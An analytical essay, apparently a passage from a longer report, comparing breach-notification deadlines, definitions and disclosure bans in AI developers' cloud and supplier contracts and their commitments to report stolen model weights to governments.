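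A developer whose model weights are stolen or leaked should not need most of the 32 days Uber took. To warn a government or another company that holds the same model, it needs to know which model was taken, and a partner's logs might show that in an afternoon. It doesn't have to find the names and addresses of 149,346 people first.

Adding a company to the chain can also add a delay that outsiders cannot measure. The cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines was breached on 23 October, and the intruder reached Fireworks the next day. ITPro reports that Fireworks detected and dealt with the attack that same day. It is not public whether the provider warned Fireworks in between. If its contract allowed 48 hours for a warning, the provider could have met that deadline and still told Fireworks after the intruder had arrived.

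### What the notices contained

In its public statement, Mixpanel mostly described its response, such as resetting employees' passwords, ending active sessions, blocking addresses and hiring investigators, and did not say what the attacker took. It told readers that if they had not heard from it directly, it had not identified them as affected. This is convenient for customers who trust the investigation, but it leaves customers to take the lack of an email as assurance that they are safe.

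OpenAI's notice about the same breach was far more useful. It listed the exposed details, such as names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, and stated that the attacker had obtained no passwords, keys or chats. It warned users to expect convincing phishing messages and said they did not need to reset their passwords. On 19 December, 23 days later, OpenAI corrected its public description to include some ChatGPT users and said it had already notified them individually. Dating a correction and stating what it replaces, as OpenAI did here, lets readers check whether the earlier version misled them.

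In its statement on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the access came through a vendor environment and described its apparent limit. Another company permitted to use the model would most urgently have needed to know whether the vendor's access was still open, while a government would have needed to know what the group had asked the model to do. A company can include either fact in a first notice, or state that it does not know yet, without waiting for the investigation to end.

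Uber's filing is the most instructive on timing. The notices its lawyers had to send to state attorneys general give the date of the theft and the date the vendor reported it, and explain why the alarms failed. Mixpanel, whose statement was voluntary, left out the date it first contacted its customers. Two companies are very little evidence that required notices disclose more than voluntary statements, especially since Notion published a good chronology. Still, companies that were slow have a reason to leave out dates, so a contract or law meant to obtain them should explicitly require them.

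Northflank took another approach when Wiz alerted it. According to Infobae, it asked customers to assume that all their environment variables were compromised and to replace their credentials. Environment variables are settings where programs often keep passwords and access keys. Some customers presumably replaced keys that nobody had stolen, but they could act immediately, and Northflank could warn them before it knew the full extent of the breach.

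### How soon thieves used the keys

Wiz traced what happened to stolen access keys at two companies that used the platforms breached that autumn. Infobae reports that in both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes, with a single query. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived over 30 hours. The other turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale pool and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz put the cost of the two cases at more than $100,000 at list prices.

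A notice that led the owner to revoke these two keys within three days of the theft would have prevented almost all of the misuse. Notice after nine days, the shortest possible delay in Notion's case, would have come too late for both. These are only two cases, and the three days are counted from the theft, which may happen well before anyone detects it.

A stolen key to stored weights leaves no such margin, because the thief can start copying at the first successful login, whereas thieves who resell access need time to find buyers. Cursor's key opened a storage area full of data, and a partner could just as easily hold a key to one full of model files. A partner that loses such a key should report it immediately, without waiting to find out whether the thief used it.

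## OpenAI's and Meta's contracts with the cloud provider CoreWeave

How soon a vendor has to report a breach usually depends on a contract that outsiders can't read. But CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are public. CoreWeave is an American company that rents out data centres full of AI chips. Because its shares are publicly traded, it has to file its important contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

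CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI took effect on 8 May 2025, when CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed it, a day after Sam Altman did. CoreWeave's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2025) gives the same date. A loan document on Boardroom Alpha, a site that collects company filings, refers to an earlier master agreement between the two companies, dated 7 March 2025. The May agreement may therefore not govern all the computing that OpenAI rents.

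CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from 10 December 2023, two days after Intrator signed it. Meta placed a new order under it on 31 March 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026). Boardroom Alpha puts the order at about $21 billion through 2032.

CoreWeave blacked out parts of both contracts, saying they are not material and that it treats them as private. These include the time CoreWeave has to report a security incident, the special addresses for those reports, and the caps on what either company can owe the other. Both contracts also refer to an exhibit of security standards that CoreWeave left out of the filings. Readers can therefore see what CoreWeave must report to its customers but not how fast. The number of hours would be of little use to a thief, but other customers might use it to bargain for the same deadline.

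### Whether OpenAI's weights count as confidential information

CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would use its machines to train its "most advanced next-generation models", so secret weights are very likely on them. Whether CoreWeave must report their theft depends on a chain of definitions:

1. OpenAI rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which it runs its own software. Everything OpenAI sets up there belongs to the "Customer Environment".
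2. "Processed Customer Data" means files and other material uploaded, created, modified or stored in that environment. Training creates weight files there, so they qualify. They don't need to contain personal data.
3. A "Security Incident", however, concerns "Confidential Information". This is confidential or proprietary material that one company discloses to the other, or that the other obtains by inspection or observation. It must carry a confidential label, or its nature must make the secrecy obvious. Unreleased weights are obviously secret.
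4. The word "disclosed" leaves a doubt. CoreWeave owns the machines but may not look at the files on them. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI never disclosed its weights to CoreWeave, just as someone who rents a storage locker doesn't disclose the contents to the landlord.

Other clauses make that argument weak. One refers to a Security Incident "impacting the Customer Environment and/or Processed Customer Data", which would be odd wording if such data could not be confidential. Another deals with damages for disclosing Processed Customer Data in breach of the confidentiality section. Theft of weights is therefore probably a Security Incident, but OpenAI has to rely on inference to protect its most valuable files. Meta's contract avoids the problem by stating that Meta's confidential information includes Processed Customer Data.

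### What "irrespective of cause" leaves out

Under OpenAI's contract, a Security Incident occurs when confidential information goes missing or reaches an unauthorised party, "irrespective of cause". CoreWeave therefore can't delay its report until it knows how the thief got in or who was at fault.

The definition then makes an exception for losses due to an act or omission "by such Party in breach of this Agreement". "Such Party" most likely means the owner of the information. On this reading, if OpenAI guards an account key carelessly, in breach of its own security duties, and a thief uses the key to copy weights, the theft is not a Security Incident and CoreWeave doesn't have to notify OpenAI. CoreWeave would be wise to report the theft anyway, because OpenAI would need the warning just as much and CoreWeave can't know at first whether OpenAI was careless.

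The definition also covers any unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facilities associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if the intruder doesn't reach the information itself. Oddly, the same break-in at CoreWeave's own data centre is reportable only if the information was lost, disclosed or accessed.

Neither contract requires CoreWeave to notify its customer of a mere suspicion. The OpenAI contract requires CoreWeave to monitor its systems for suspicious activity, including attempted break-ins, but the duty to notify begins only with an actual Security Incident. This matters because CoreWeave is allowed to see very little. It can collect statistics on capacity and security events, but not in a form that would reveal OpenAI's data. If 500 gigabytes left at night, CoreWeave would need to ask OpenAI to find out whether the transfer was legitimate, and nothing in the published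 text obliges it to ask. A volume threshold would close this gap by requiring the provider to call the customer when transfers to an unfamiliar address exceed a set number of gigabytes an hour.

### A missing word in Meta's definition

Meta's definition of a Security Incident covers any unauthorised or accidental loss, destruction, use or disclosure of, or access to, confidential information, as well as a breach of the safeguards around that information. The definition ends with the words "rises to the level of a security breach or incident" under the applicable privacy and security laws. A word such as "that" seems to be missing before "rises", so it is unclear how much of the definition the ending restricts.

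If the definition's ending restricts only the words about safeguards, a theft of weights is reportable whatever the law says. If it restricts the whole definition, the theft is reportable only where a privacy or security law treats it as a breach. Many such laws concern personal data, so the theft of Meta's best model without any user records might not count as a Security Incident.

The ending is better read as restricting only the words about safeguards. It directly follows those words, and courts often attach a closing qualifier to the nearest phrase. The definition also expressly mentions Processed Customer Data, which covers files of any kind, while the contract has a separate term for personal data. This reading also makes commercial sense, because without a restriction on safeguards CoreWeave would have to report even minor lapses, such as an unlocked cabinet.

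Still, whether Meta hears of a theft shouldn't depend on a disputed point of grammar. Even on the better reading, CoreWeave may not have to report an intruder who gets past the safeguards but leaves no proof of opening any file, unless privacy law covers the break-in itself. Naming model weights in the definition would make clear that it covers their theft, and removing the reference to privacy law would extend it to such break-ins.

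### The two contracts side by side

| | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss, disclosure or access, whatever the cause; intrusion into a subcontractor's relevant facilities | Loss, destruction, use, disclosure or access; broken safeguards, if the law counts them as a breach |
| CoreWeave's clock | "Without undue delay", with a blacked-out limit, from awareness | "Immediately", with a blacked-out limit or the legal one if shorter, from discovery |
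| Customer's clock | 72 hours at most | "Promptly"; "immediately" for unauthorised access to its account |
| Content of CoreWeave's notice | Nature of the incident; measures taken; measures recommended | The same, plus the resources affected, measures planned and a contact point |
| Containment | CoreWeave acts in consultation with OpenAI | CoreWeave may suspend service to protect its systems; Meta may cut CoreWeave's access to data |
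| Cost | CoreWeave covers outsiders' claims to the extent that its security failures caused the incident | Blacked-out cap on claims over security failures |
| Statements to outsiders | General confidentiality duties | CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval, with exceptions for legal duties |

Meta's contract provides for better notice than OpenAI's. If CoreWeave names the storage area that the intruder reached, Meta can look up which model was there, even though CoreWeave doesn't know. Meta's contract also lets CoreWeave send what it has at once and add the rest "without undue delay as it becomes available", so CoreWeave has no excuse for holding back an incomplete report. OpenAI's contract has no procedure for reporting in stages, but it requires CoreWeave to summarise the incident only "to the extent possible", which should also allow early notice.

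Neither list includes how much data was taken or whether the thief's route is still open, though CoreWeave could often determine both from its own equipment. The contracts also set no visible deadline for handing over logs. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to preserve all related records and cooperate fully, but OpenAI waited 17 days for Mixpanel's dataset and could wait as long for CoreWeave's logs. Meta can demand information, but the clause seems to tie that right to its duties under data protection law, which may not apply to stolen weights without personal data.

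Email adds another delay, because under both contracts CoreWeave's notices count as received 24 hours after it sends them. If the redacted deadline were 48 hours and depended on receipt, CoreWeave would have to send its email within the first 24. Meta's notices to CoreWeave count as received only after 72 hours. If a theft is in progress, someone should telephone.

### OpenAI's 72 hours, and who stops the transfer

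OpenAI must tell CoreWeave about a Security Incident that affects CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information as promptly as reasonably practicable, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If a thief reached OpenAI's machines through a flaw in CoreWeave's software and OpenAI noticed first, CoreWeave might not hear of the flaw for three days, and its other customers would remain exposed in the meantime. OpenAI might also argue that it owes no notice if the thief took only OpenAI's own weights, because the definition of a Security Incident refers to "the other Party's" confidential information.

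CoreWeave is primarily responsible for investigating, mitigating and curing incidents in its own systems, and OpenAI for those in the Customer Environment. This division works for a failed CoreWeave lock or a stolen OpenAI password. It works less well when a thief enters through CoreWeave's hardware and takes OpenAI's files, because the contract does not specify who leads the response to an incident that involves both sides. It would be sensible for CoreWeave to trace the thief's route while OpenAI works out which weights were taken.

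Someone has to be able to cut the connection during a theft. OpenAI's contract bars CoreWeave from suspending the service "at any time for any reason", except for legal orders, agreed maintenance, events beyond CoreWeave's control and unpaid bills. The exceptions also refer to the missing security exhibit, which provides for suspension at OpenAI's request. After an incident, CoreWeave must take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm", but in consultation with OpenAI.

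OpenAI has a good reason for this, since a false alarm that halts a large training run would be expensive, and OpenAI knows better than CoreWeave which transfers are normal. CoreWeave might also be able to block one outbound connection without that counting as a suspension under the contract. But if a CoreWeave engineer sees model weights being copied out slowly over several days and nobody at OpenAI answers, the engineer needs clear authority to stop the transfer.

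Meta's contract lets CoreWeave suspend service at its sole discretion to protect the security of its own network, hardware or associated systems, or those of its providers. This doesn't clearly cover a threat only to Meta's files, though a thief on the network would usually threaten CoreWeave's systems too.

Meta can limit or end CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the contract, or if CoreWeave won't answer reasonable requests about its security practices. The contract doesn't list a security incident alone as grounds for doing so. Meta would also find it hard to cut off access quickly, because the files are on CoreWeave's disks. Meta can revoke passwords and encryption keys that it controls, but it can't remove the disks from CoreWeave's machines.

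### Who pays for a theft

CoreWeave's notice of a security breach can become evidence against it, so the rules on liability affect what its lawyers will let it write. Under the OpenAI contract, sending a notice is not a prima facie acknowledgement of fault unless CoreWeave expressly states otherwise in it. Meta's contract has no equivalent sentence in its section on security breaches.

CoreWeave may still face uncapped liability if OpenAI's weights are stolen. The contract caps each company's liability at a redacted amount, with a separate cap for CoreWeave's breaches of the security standards. Liability for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality is not capped. If poor security let a thief copy the weights, CoreWeave would argue that this was a capped breach of the security standards, while OpenAI would argue that it was an uncapped breach of the duty to protect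 confidential information. Damages as large as the value of a frontier model could depend on which argument a court accepted.

Meta's contract favours CoreWeave on this point. A breach of the security section "shall not constitute a breach" of the confidentiality section, so a separate, redacted liability cap applies. The visible text also excludes liability for lost profits, which would probably be most of Meta's loss. CoreWeave accepts no liability for data lost through the actions of anyone using Meta's account or passwords, "whether authorized or not", which would include a thief with a stolen password.

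OpenAI negotiated better terms for the work that follows an incident. CoreWeave reimburses OpenAI for helping with its investigations, unless OpenAI's own security failure caused the problem. The cost of notifying individuals or government agencies counts as direct damage, so the exclusion for indirect losses doesn't apply. OpenAI therefore has less reason to limit notifications to save money when it has a claim against CoreWeave.

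### Whether Meta could hold up a warning to others

Meta's contract forbids CoreWeave to tell any third party about a Security Incident without Meta's prior written approval, including the media, vendors, consumers, regulators and the people affected. Data protection law overrides the ban. CoreWeave may also make other statements that the law requires, as long as it promptly gives Meta a copy where it legally can. Neither exception covers a voluntary call to the FBI or to another customer.

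Another clause may allow CoreWeave to report an incident to the government. CoreWeave reserves the right to disclose information to a governmental body to investigate credible risks to its network, after giving Meta reasonable notice where the law allows. CoreWeave's lawyers could rely on this clause, but Meta's lawyers would reply that the ban deals specifically with incidents and names regulators. Until the two sides agreed, the cautious choice for CoreWeave would be to say nothing.

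CoreWeave's customer list makes the ban more serious. CoreWeave says that nine of the top ten AI model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use its cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a single flaw in its management software could expose most of the world's leading models.

Suppose CoreWeave learns on Monday that an intruder used such a flaw to reach Meta's storage. It tells Meta on Tuesday and asks for permission to warn Anthropic. The contract gives Meta no deadline to answer, and Meta's lawyers take until Thursday. In the Fireworks case, an intruder got from a cloud provider to Fireworks' machines in a day, so a warning on Thursday could easily be too late.

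CoreWeave could instead send its other customers a security bulletin that describes the flaw but not the break-in. That would probably be allowed, since the flaw is in CoreWeave's own software. But the customers would also want the intruder's IP addresses, the account involved and the time of entry. The more of these details CoreWeave includes, the more clearly the bulletin is a statement about Meta's incident.

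If the intruder has already reached OpenAI's files, CoreWeave owes OpenAI notice under OpenAI's own contract and could describe that intrusion without mentioning Meta. The ban does the most harm to customers the intruder hasn't reached yet, who could also benefit most from a warning.

OpenAI's contract doesn't specifically ban discussing incidents, but its general confidentiality rules partly restrict it. CoreWeave may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders without written consent unless the law requires it, and even the contract's existence is confidential. OpenAI is also restricted. If it tests CoreWeave's systems and finds a vulnerability, it must promptly give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. OpenAI shares ownership of the results only for parts built to its own specifications. If OpenAI found a way to steal Anthropic's weights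 from CoreWeave, it might therefore have no right to tell Anthropic.

There is a decent case for these restrictions. CoreWeave may not know what the stolen files were, so its early statements could be wrong, as Fireworks' first message to Notion was. An announcement also alerts the thief, and if it reveals a flaw that CoreWeave hasn't fixed, other intruders could exploit it. Customers may be more willing to share details with an investigator who can't publish them. And since Meta owns the weights, it is the right company to speak to the press about their loss.

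These are good arguments against a press release but much weaker ones against a private warning to ten security teams. The contracts could keep the ban on public statements but let CoreWeave immediately give the technical details to other exposed customers and government security agencies, without naming the victim. Rivals would sometimes guess the name, because few companies train frontier models. Meta might dislike that if it were the victim, but it would receive the same warning if the intruder started with OpenAI.

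### Other computing contracts

In another contract, CoreWeave agrees to cover outsiders' claims over a Security Incident except to the extent that the customer caused it. The clause doesn't name the customer, which may be OpenAI under its March 2025 agreement. This clause protects the customer more broadly than OpenAI's May 2025 contract, where CoreWeave's specific promise on security incidents applies only to the extent that CoreWeave broke the security standards. If a thief used a flaw that neither company could have known about, CoreWeave would have to pay outsiders' claims under the broader clause, but under the May contract OpenAI would need another ground for making CoreWeave pay.

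OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company, would be a useful comparison because Cerebras hosts the machines itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) describes an agreement for 750 megawatts of computing power to run OpenAI's models. The companies did not disclose the terms at the time, but Cerebras has since filed a number of redacted contracts. BamSEC's index of those filings, *Cerebras Systems Inc*, lists no title that mentions OpenAI, but several titles name no customer, so the contract may be among them.

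Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) quotes Intrator calling the agreement a "multibillion-dollar contract". According to capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the contract appears in none of CoreWeave's filings with the securities regulator. Outsiders can't check whether it contains the same ban on statements as Meta's contract, or within how many hours CoreWeave must call Anthropic.

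Anthropic relies on many other suppliers. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a deal worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists other large contracts, including ones with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nscale and Lambda. Not all of these firms will hold Claude's weights, but if an intruder stole a password that worked at three of them, Anthropic might have to check three contracts, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline.

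## How AI companies' published terms and policies compare

CoreWeave negotiated its contracts with OpenAI and Meta individually, and it blacked out the deadlines for reporting a breach. Many other suppliers sign standard terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic post theirs online, so anyone can read the deadlines. OpenAI gives suppliers 24 or 48 hours, depending on the work. Anthropic gives them 48 or 72 hours, or sets no fixed deadline. AI companies are much vaguer about what they would tell a government if someone stole their weights.

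### OpenAI's terms for suppliers and subcontractors

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) apply to companies that sell it goods, software or services. Suppliers must notify OpenAI in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of an "actual or suspected" security incident. The visible text of CoreWeave's contract doesn't require notice of suspected incidents, so an ordinary software vendor appears to have a stricter duty than the company that houses OpenAI's training runs. The 48-hour rule was already in place when Mixpanel detected its breach in November 2025, though Mixpanel may have negotiated different terms.

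The rule covers only OpenAI's data on the systems of the supplier or its subprocessors (the supplier's own suppliers). If someone used a supplier engineer's login to copy weights from OpenAI's servers, the weights would never be on the supplier's machines, so their theft seems to fall outside the rule. If an outsider stole the engineer's password from the supplier, the supplier would probably have to report the password theft, because "OpenAI Data" includes any information it received from OpenAI. If the engineer copied the weights, the supplier can argue that it owes no notice.

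OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require subcontractors that do consulting, implementation or support work to report any actual or "reasonably suspected" compromise of their own systems or OpenAI's within 24 hours.

These newer measures mention model weights only in the definition of customer data, which covers weights that belong to OpenAI's customers or derive from their material. OpenAI's own weights would fall under "Confidential Data", meaning anything the subcontractor receives, accesses or stores for OpenAI, so their theft is also reportable. It is odd that the measures name customers' weights but not OpenAI's own, since a thief would want those most.

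OpenAI sets an even shorter deadline for staff changes: when someone with a login that OpenAI manages leaves the subcontractor, the subcontractor must tell OpenAI within two hours. It has 24 hours to report a stolen password, even though the theft gives someone who means harm access to the same account.

After the first notice, the subcontractor must contain and investigate the incident, preserve the evidence, and provide relevant logs on request. OpenAI sets no deadline for the logs, although it once waited 17 days for Mixpanel's dataset. The older supplier measures also entitle OpenAI to logs on request, but they are weak on containment. Their incident section requires a response plan and "reasonable measures to mitigate the risks of further Security Incidents". Read literally, the second requirement is about future incidents.

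### Anthropic's terms for contractors, partners and customers

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) covers companies that sell it services. A contractor that becomes aware of a security incident must promptly stop the unauthorised access, secure the information and email Anthropic, at most 48 hours after discovery. It must do so even if it hasn't established what happened or how far the intruder got. It then has to provide:

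- a description of the information affected and the likely consequences
- the date and time of the incident
- the circumstances, such as loss, theft or copying
- the measures it has taken and those it proposes
- contacts who will stay available until both sides agree that the incident is over

This list is better than the one in either CoreWeave contract because it requires a date. But that is the date of the incident, not of its discovery, so Anthropic could not tell from the notice whether the contractor had met the 48-hour limit. The list also seems designed for personal data, since it requires the number of records and individuals concerned. If weights were stolen, Anthropic would more urgently need to know how many gigabytes were taken, whether the thief has the decryption key, and whether the route used to take them is still open.

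The agreement doesn't define "security incident". It does make weights confidential, because each side's existing intellectual property counts as its confidential information. A contractor that handles Claude's weights therefore couldn't argue that Anthropic never disclosed them. Under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, the confidentiality of weights has to be inferred.

Anthropic's other terms require less. Its *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) requires consultants to "promptly notify" Anthropic of any unauthorised use or disclosure of confidential information. It sets no deadline in hours, doesn't list what the notice must contain and doesn't mention suspected access. A short clause suits a person working alone, who probably has no security team, but "within 24 hours of noticing" is as easy to understand as "promptly" and harder to dispute later.

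Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* covers firms that help promote Claude and bring in customers. It gives them 72 hours to report a "confirmed" security incident affecting Anthropic's confidential information, starting when they become aware of it. These firms are unlikely to hold weights, since membership doesn't even give them the right to use Claude, which may be why Anthropic gives them longer. But outsiders reportedly used stolen information about Anthropic's past practices to help find Mythos Preview, and a marketing partner could lose that sort of information.

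Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to notify the company promptly if they believe their Claude account has been compromised. This low threshold is sensible because Anthropic can restore a suspended account if the customer was wrong. The terms don't mention model weights, and they don't promise that Anthropic will tell customers if someone steals Claude's weights. Such a theft could also harm customers, because a thief can practise attacks on the stolen copy indefinitely and then use the successful ones against customers' products.

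### Five deadlines for the same break-in

Suppose an alarm at 9 a.m. on Monday suggests that an intruder is in a partner's storage, and at 9 a.m. on Thursday an investigator confirms that the intruder copied confidential files. The partner's latest time for telling the developer depends on which terms it signed:

- OpenAI's professional services measures: Tuesday, 9 a.m.
- OpenAI's supplier measures: Wednesday, 9 a.m.
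- Anthropic's inbound services agreement: Wednesday, 9 a.m., if the alarm counts as discovery, or Saturday, 9 a.m., if only confirmation does
- Anthropic's partner network agreement: Sunday, 9 a.m.
- Anthropic's agreement with individual consultants: no fixed time

Wednesday is the better reading of the inbound services agreement, because the contractor must report before it has determined the nature or extent of the incident. The contractor's lawyer could still argue for Saturday, since Anthropic didn't define the term.

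The latest fixed deadline falls five days after the earliest. Two of those days come from the difference between 24 and 72 hours, and the other three come from the word "confirmed". That word also gives partners a bad incentive, because a partner has longer to report if it investigates slowly and may never have to report if it doesn't investigate at all. If Anthropic wanted earlier warnings from these partners, deleting "confirmed" would help more than shortening the deadline.

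OpenAI requires suppliers to hold their subprocessors to security terms at least as strict as its own. If a supplier copies the 48-hour reporting limit into those contracts, the two limits add up, and OpenAI may not hear of a subprocessor's breach for four days.

### Who else a subcontractor may warn

OpenAI's professional services measures forbid subcontractors from notifying customers, regulators, affected people or other third parties about an incident involving OpenAI's data or systems, unless OpenAI directs the notice or the law requires it. Even then, subcontractors must coordinate with OpenAI where they legally can, and OpenAI controls the timing, content and manner of the notice. If a government agency asks a subcontractor for confidential data, the subcontractor must, where the law allows, tell OpenAI and seek its written instructions before disclosing anything.

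This is much like Meta's ban on statements by CoreWeave and causes a similar problem for firms that work for several developers. A consulting firm might have one team at OpenAI and another at Anthropic. (OpenAI doesn't let the same people do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without its approval.) Suppose an intruder breaks into the login system that both teams share and has so far taken only OpenAI's files. Anthropic would want to know immediately, but to OpenAI it is a third party. If the firm's contract with Anthropic also requires a warning, that doesn't obviously help, because the exception mentions duties under law but not duties under other contracts.

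OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting control, because some subcontractors work inside its customers' systems and could easily give a customer a wrong account of an incident before OpenAI had heard of it. But that doesn't justify forbidding a private technical warning to another developer's security team.

### What an honest report can cost the contractor

Under OpenAI's supplier measures, a supplier reimburses the costs of an incident only if it broke the security rules. Under the professional services measures, a subcontractor pays the reasonable costs of any incident, whether or not it broke the rules, up to the liability limit in its agreement. The listed costs are customer notices, call centres and credit monitoring, which a company needs after losing personal data. Stolen weights would cause far larger losses of other kinds.

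Anthropic's inbound services agreement is harsher. It normally limits each side's liability to the amount Anthropic pays the contractor and excludes lost profits, but neither protection applies to breaches of the section on confidentiality and security. Anthropic can also end the agreement immediately over such a breach. A small contractor whose poor security lets a thief copy a frontier model could therefore lose Anthropic as a customer and face a claim for many times what the company is worth.

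Unlimited liability gives contractors a strong reason to protect the weights, but after a break-in it also gives them a reason not to report it. A contractor that suspects a theft knows that its email to Anthropic could be used against it in a lawsuit. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave reduces this fear by providing that a notice is not an admission of fault. Neither OpenAI's published measures nor Anthropic's agreement includes a similar provision, and the developers would lose very little by adding one. They could also reduce the liability of a contractor that reports early, though this would benefit even a contractor that had been careless for years.

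Individual consultants have less to fear, since Anthropic caps their liability at the amount it owes them.

### Customers that hold the weights themselves

A customer that runs a closed model on its own servers, as Mistral's early-access customer may have done with Miqu, needs different terms from a customer with an account. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes there is an attack on its services. If the model ran on the customer's servers, Anthropic would have no account to suspend, so the customer would have to contain the attack itself.

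A licence for such weights could borrow most of what it needs from the supplier terms. OpenAI's terms could supply the 24-hour deadline, the rule that suspicion triggers the duty to report, and the duty to preserve evidence. Anthropic's could supply the permission to report before the facts are settled. The licence would also need a duty, absent from both sets of terms, to keep a count of every copy of the weights and report any that goes missing or turns up unexpectedly.

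How long the customer keeps its logs also matters. OpenAI requires subcontractors to keep security logs for at least a year, and Anthropic requires contractors to keep access logs for at least 90 days. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and either set of logs could have been deleted by then. Storing access logs for one set of weight files is cheap, so a licence could reasonably require the customer to keep them for as long as it holds the model.

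### Whether a hosting company's staff are insiders

Cloud companies hold the weights of some of the most capable closed models. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would host Claude, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy that sets out which safeguards its models need.

The policy then in force promised that Anthropic's more capable models would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The critic said that Claude's weights were in many Amazon and Google data centres, and would now be in Microsoft's. He said that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered it, a team of corporate spies could open the machines and extract the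 weights. He and most of the people he consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so they didn't think the exclusion applied.

Anthropic employees disagreed. One said that the company applied the same level of protection in cloud environments as elsewhere. Another took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, and believed partners had fewer such people than Anthropic did. He also thought the weights were well protected against partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. A defender of the cloud companies added that Amazon designs its hardware to prevent its own operators from accessing customers' data. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of breaking such protections.

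The critic himself thought this unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%. Others thought even that was far too high, because executives would be risking prison and the company's reputation to steal from a customer.

The Anthropic employee clarified that Anthropic could still treat a theft as a security incident even if the attacker was outside the scope of its security standard. He was giving his own view, not announcing a policy, but he was right to separate the scope of the standard from what counts as an incident. A reporting rule has to cover the attackers who get through, and those are most likely to be the ones the company didn't expect to stop when it set its standard.

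The exchange also exposed a problem with contracts that cover only unauthorised access. An engineer at a hosting company may have permission to maintain a machine that runs Claude, but not to copy the weights to another machine. Such a contract might not cover the copying, because the engineer's access was authorised. OpenAI's professional services measures are better here because they also cover unauthorised acquisition and disclosure.

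No definition would help if the host's management ordered the theft, because the host would not report itself. The developer would need its own evidence, such as access logs that the host's staff can read but can't alter.

### What the companies promise to tell governments

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice. If an incident is reportable, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" for reporting to the authorities "within the required deadlines". The framework adds no deadline of its own, so OpenAI commits only to meeting the legal deadlines.

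California's law on reporting stolen weights is fairly weak. Fortune (2026) reports that companies generally have 15 days to tell the state about unauthorised access to a model that leads to injuries or damage, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a thief had taken the weights but not yet hurt anyone, OpenAI would check whether another law applies, such as the European Union's five-day rule for stolen weights. If none does, it promises only to consider whether other "external outreach is advisable".

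OpenAI says it might learn of an incident from sources including automated monitoring, its employees, its users, regulators and the press. Anthropic, for example, may have learned from the press that outsiders were using Mythos Preview. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and either could cover a theft of weights. It should decide in advance which team contacts the government, because each might otherwise assume that the other has done so.

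Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025 and said it covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls Anthropic the first major AI company to detail such a plan.

In a proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) also says the law should require developers to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not it has caused harm. Developers would have to report within 15 days of discovering either the theft or facts that would lead them to reasonably believe one had occurred. The government would share the reports with relevant federal agencies and national laboratories and exempt them from public records requests.

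This would be a better trigger than California's, because governments would hear about the theft while they could still prepare for the harm. The deadline is less impressive, since Anthropic gives its contractors 48 hours to report to it but proposes to give itself 360 hours to report to the government, seven and a half times as long. There is some reason for the difference. A formal report to an agency needs more care than an email to a customer, and Anthropic's proposal would ban misleading statements in required disclosures. But a developer could do what Anthropic's agreement already requires of contractors, which is to report what it knows within 48 hours and send the results of its investigation when it has them.

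Nothing prevents Anthropic from adopting its proposed rule voluntarily before any legislature passes it.

### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, compares companies' reporting policies in its AI Safety Index, using their public documents and a survey it sends them. In the November 2025 edition, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI published their compliance documents later, so that finding is out of date for at least those two.

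The institute also looked for promises to notify governments and found two, neither of which is about theft. Anthropic said it "will notify" a relevant US government entity if a model needs stronger protections than those of Anthropic's second safety level. Google DeepMind said "we aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) had recorded the same Anthropic promise in July.

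Both promises would still be of some use after a theft. A government that already knew which models needed the strongest protection would know how seriously to take the loss of one. Google DeepMind's wording may cover the theft itself, because a dangerous model outside the company's safeguards could well pose an unmitigated risk. But the company has said only that it aims to share information, so a government could do little to make it follow through.

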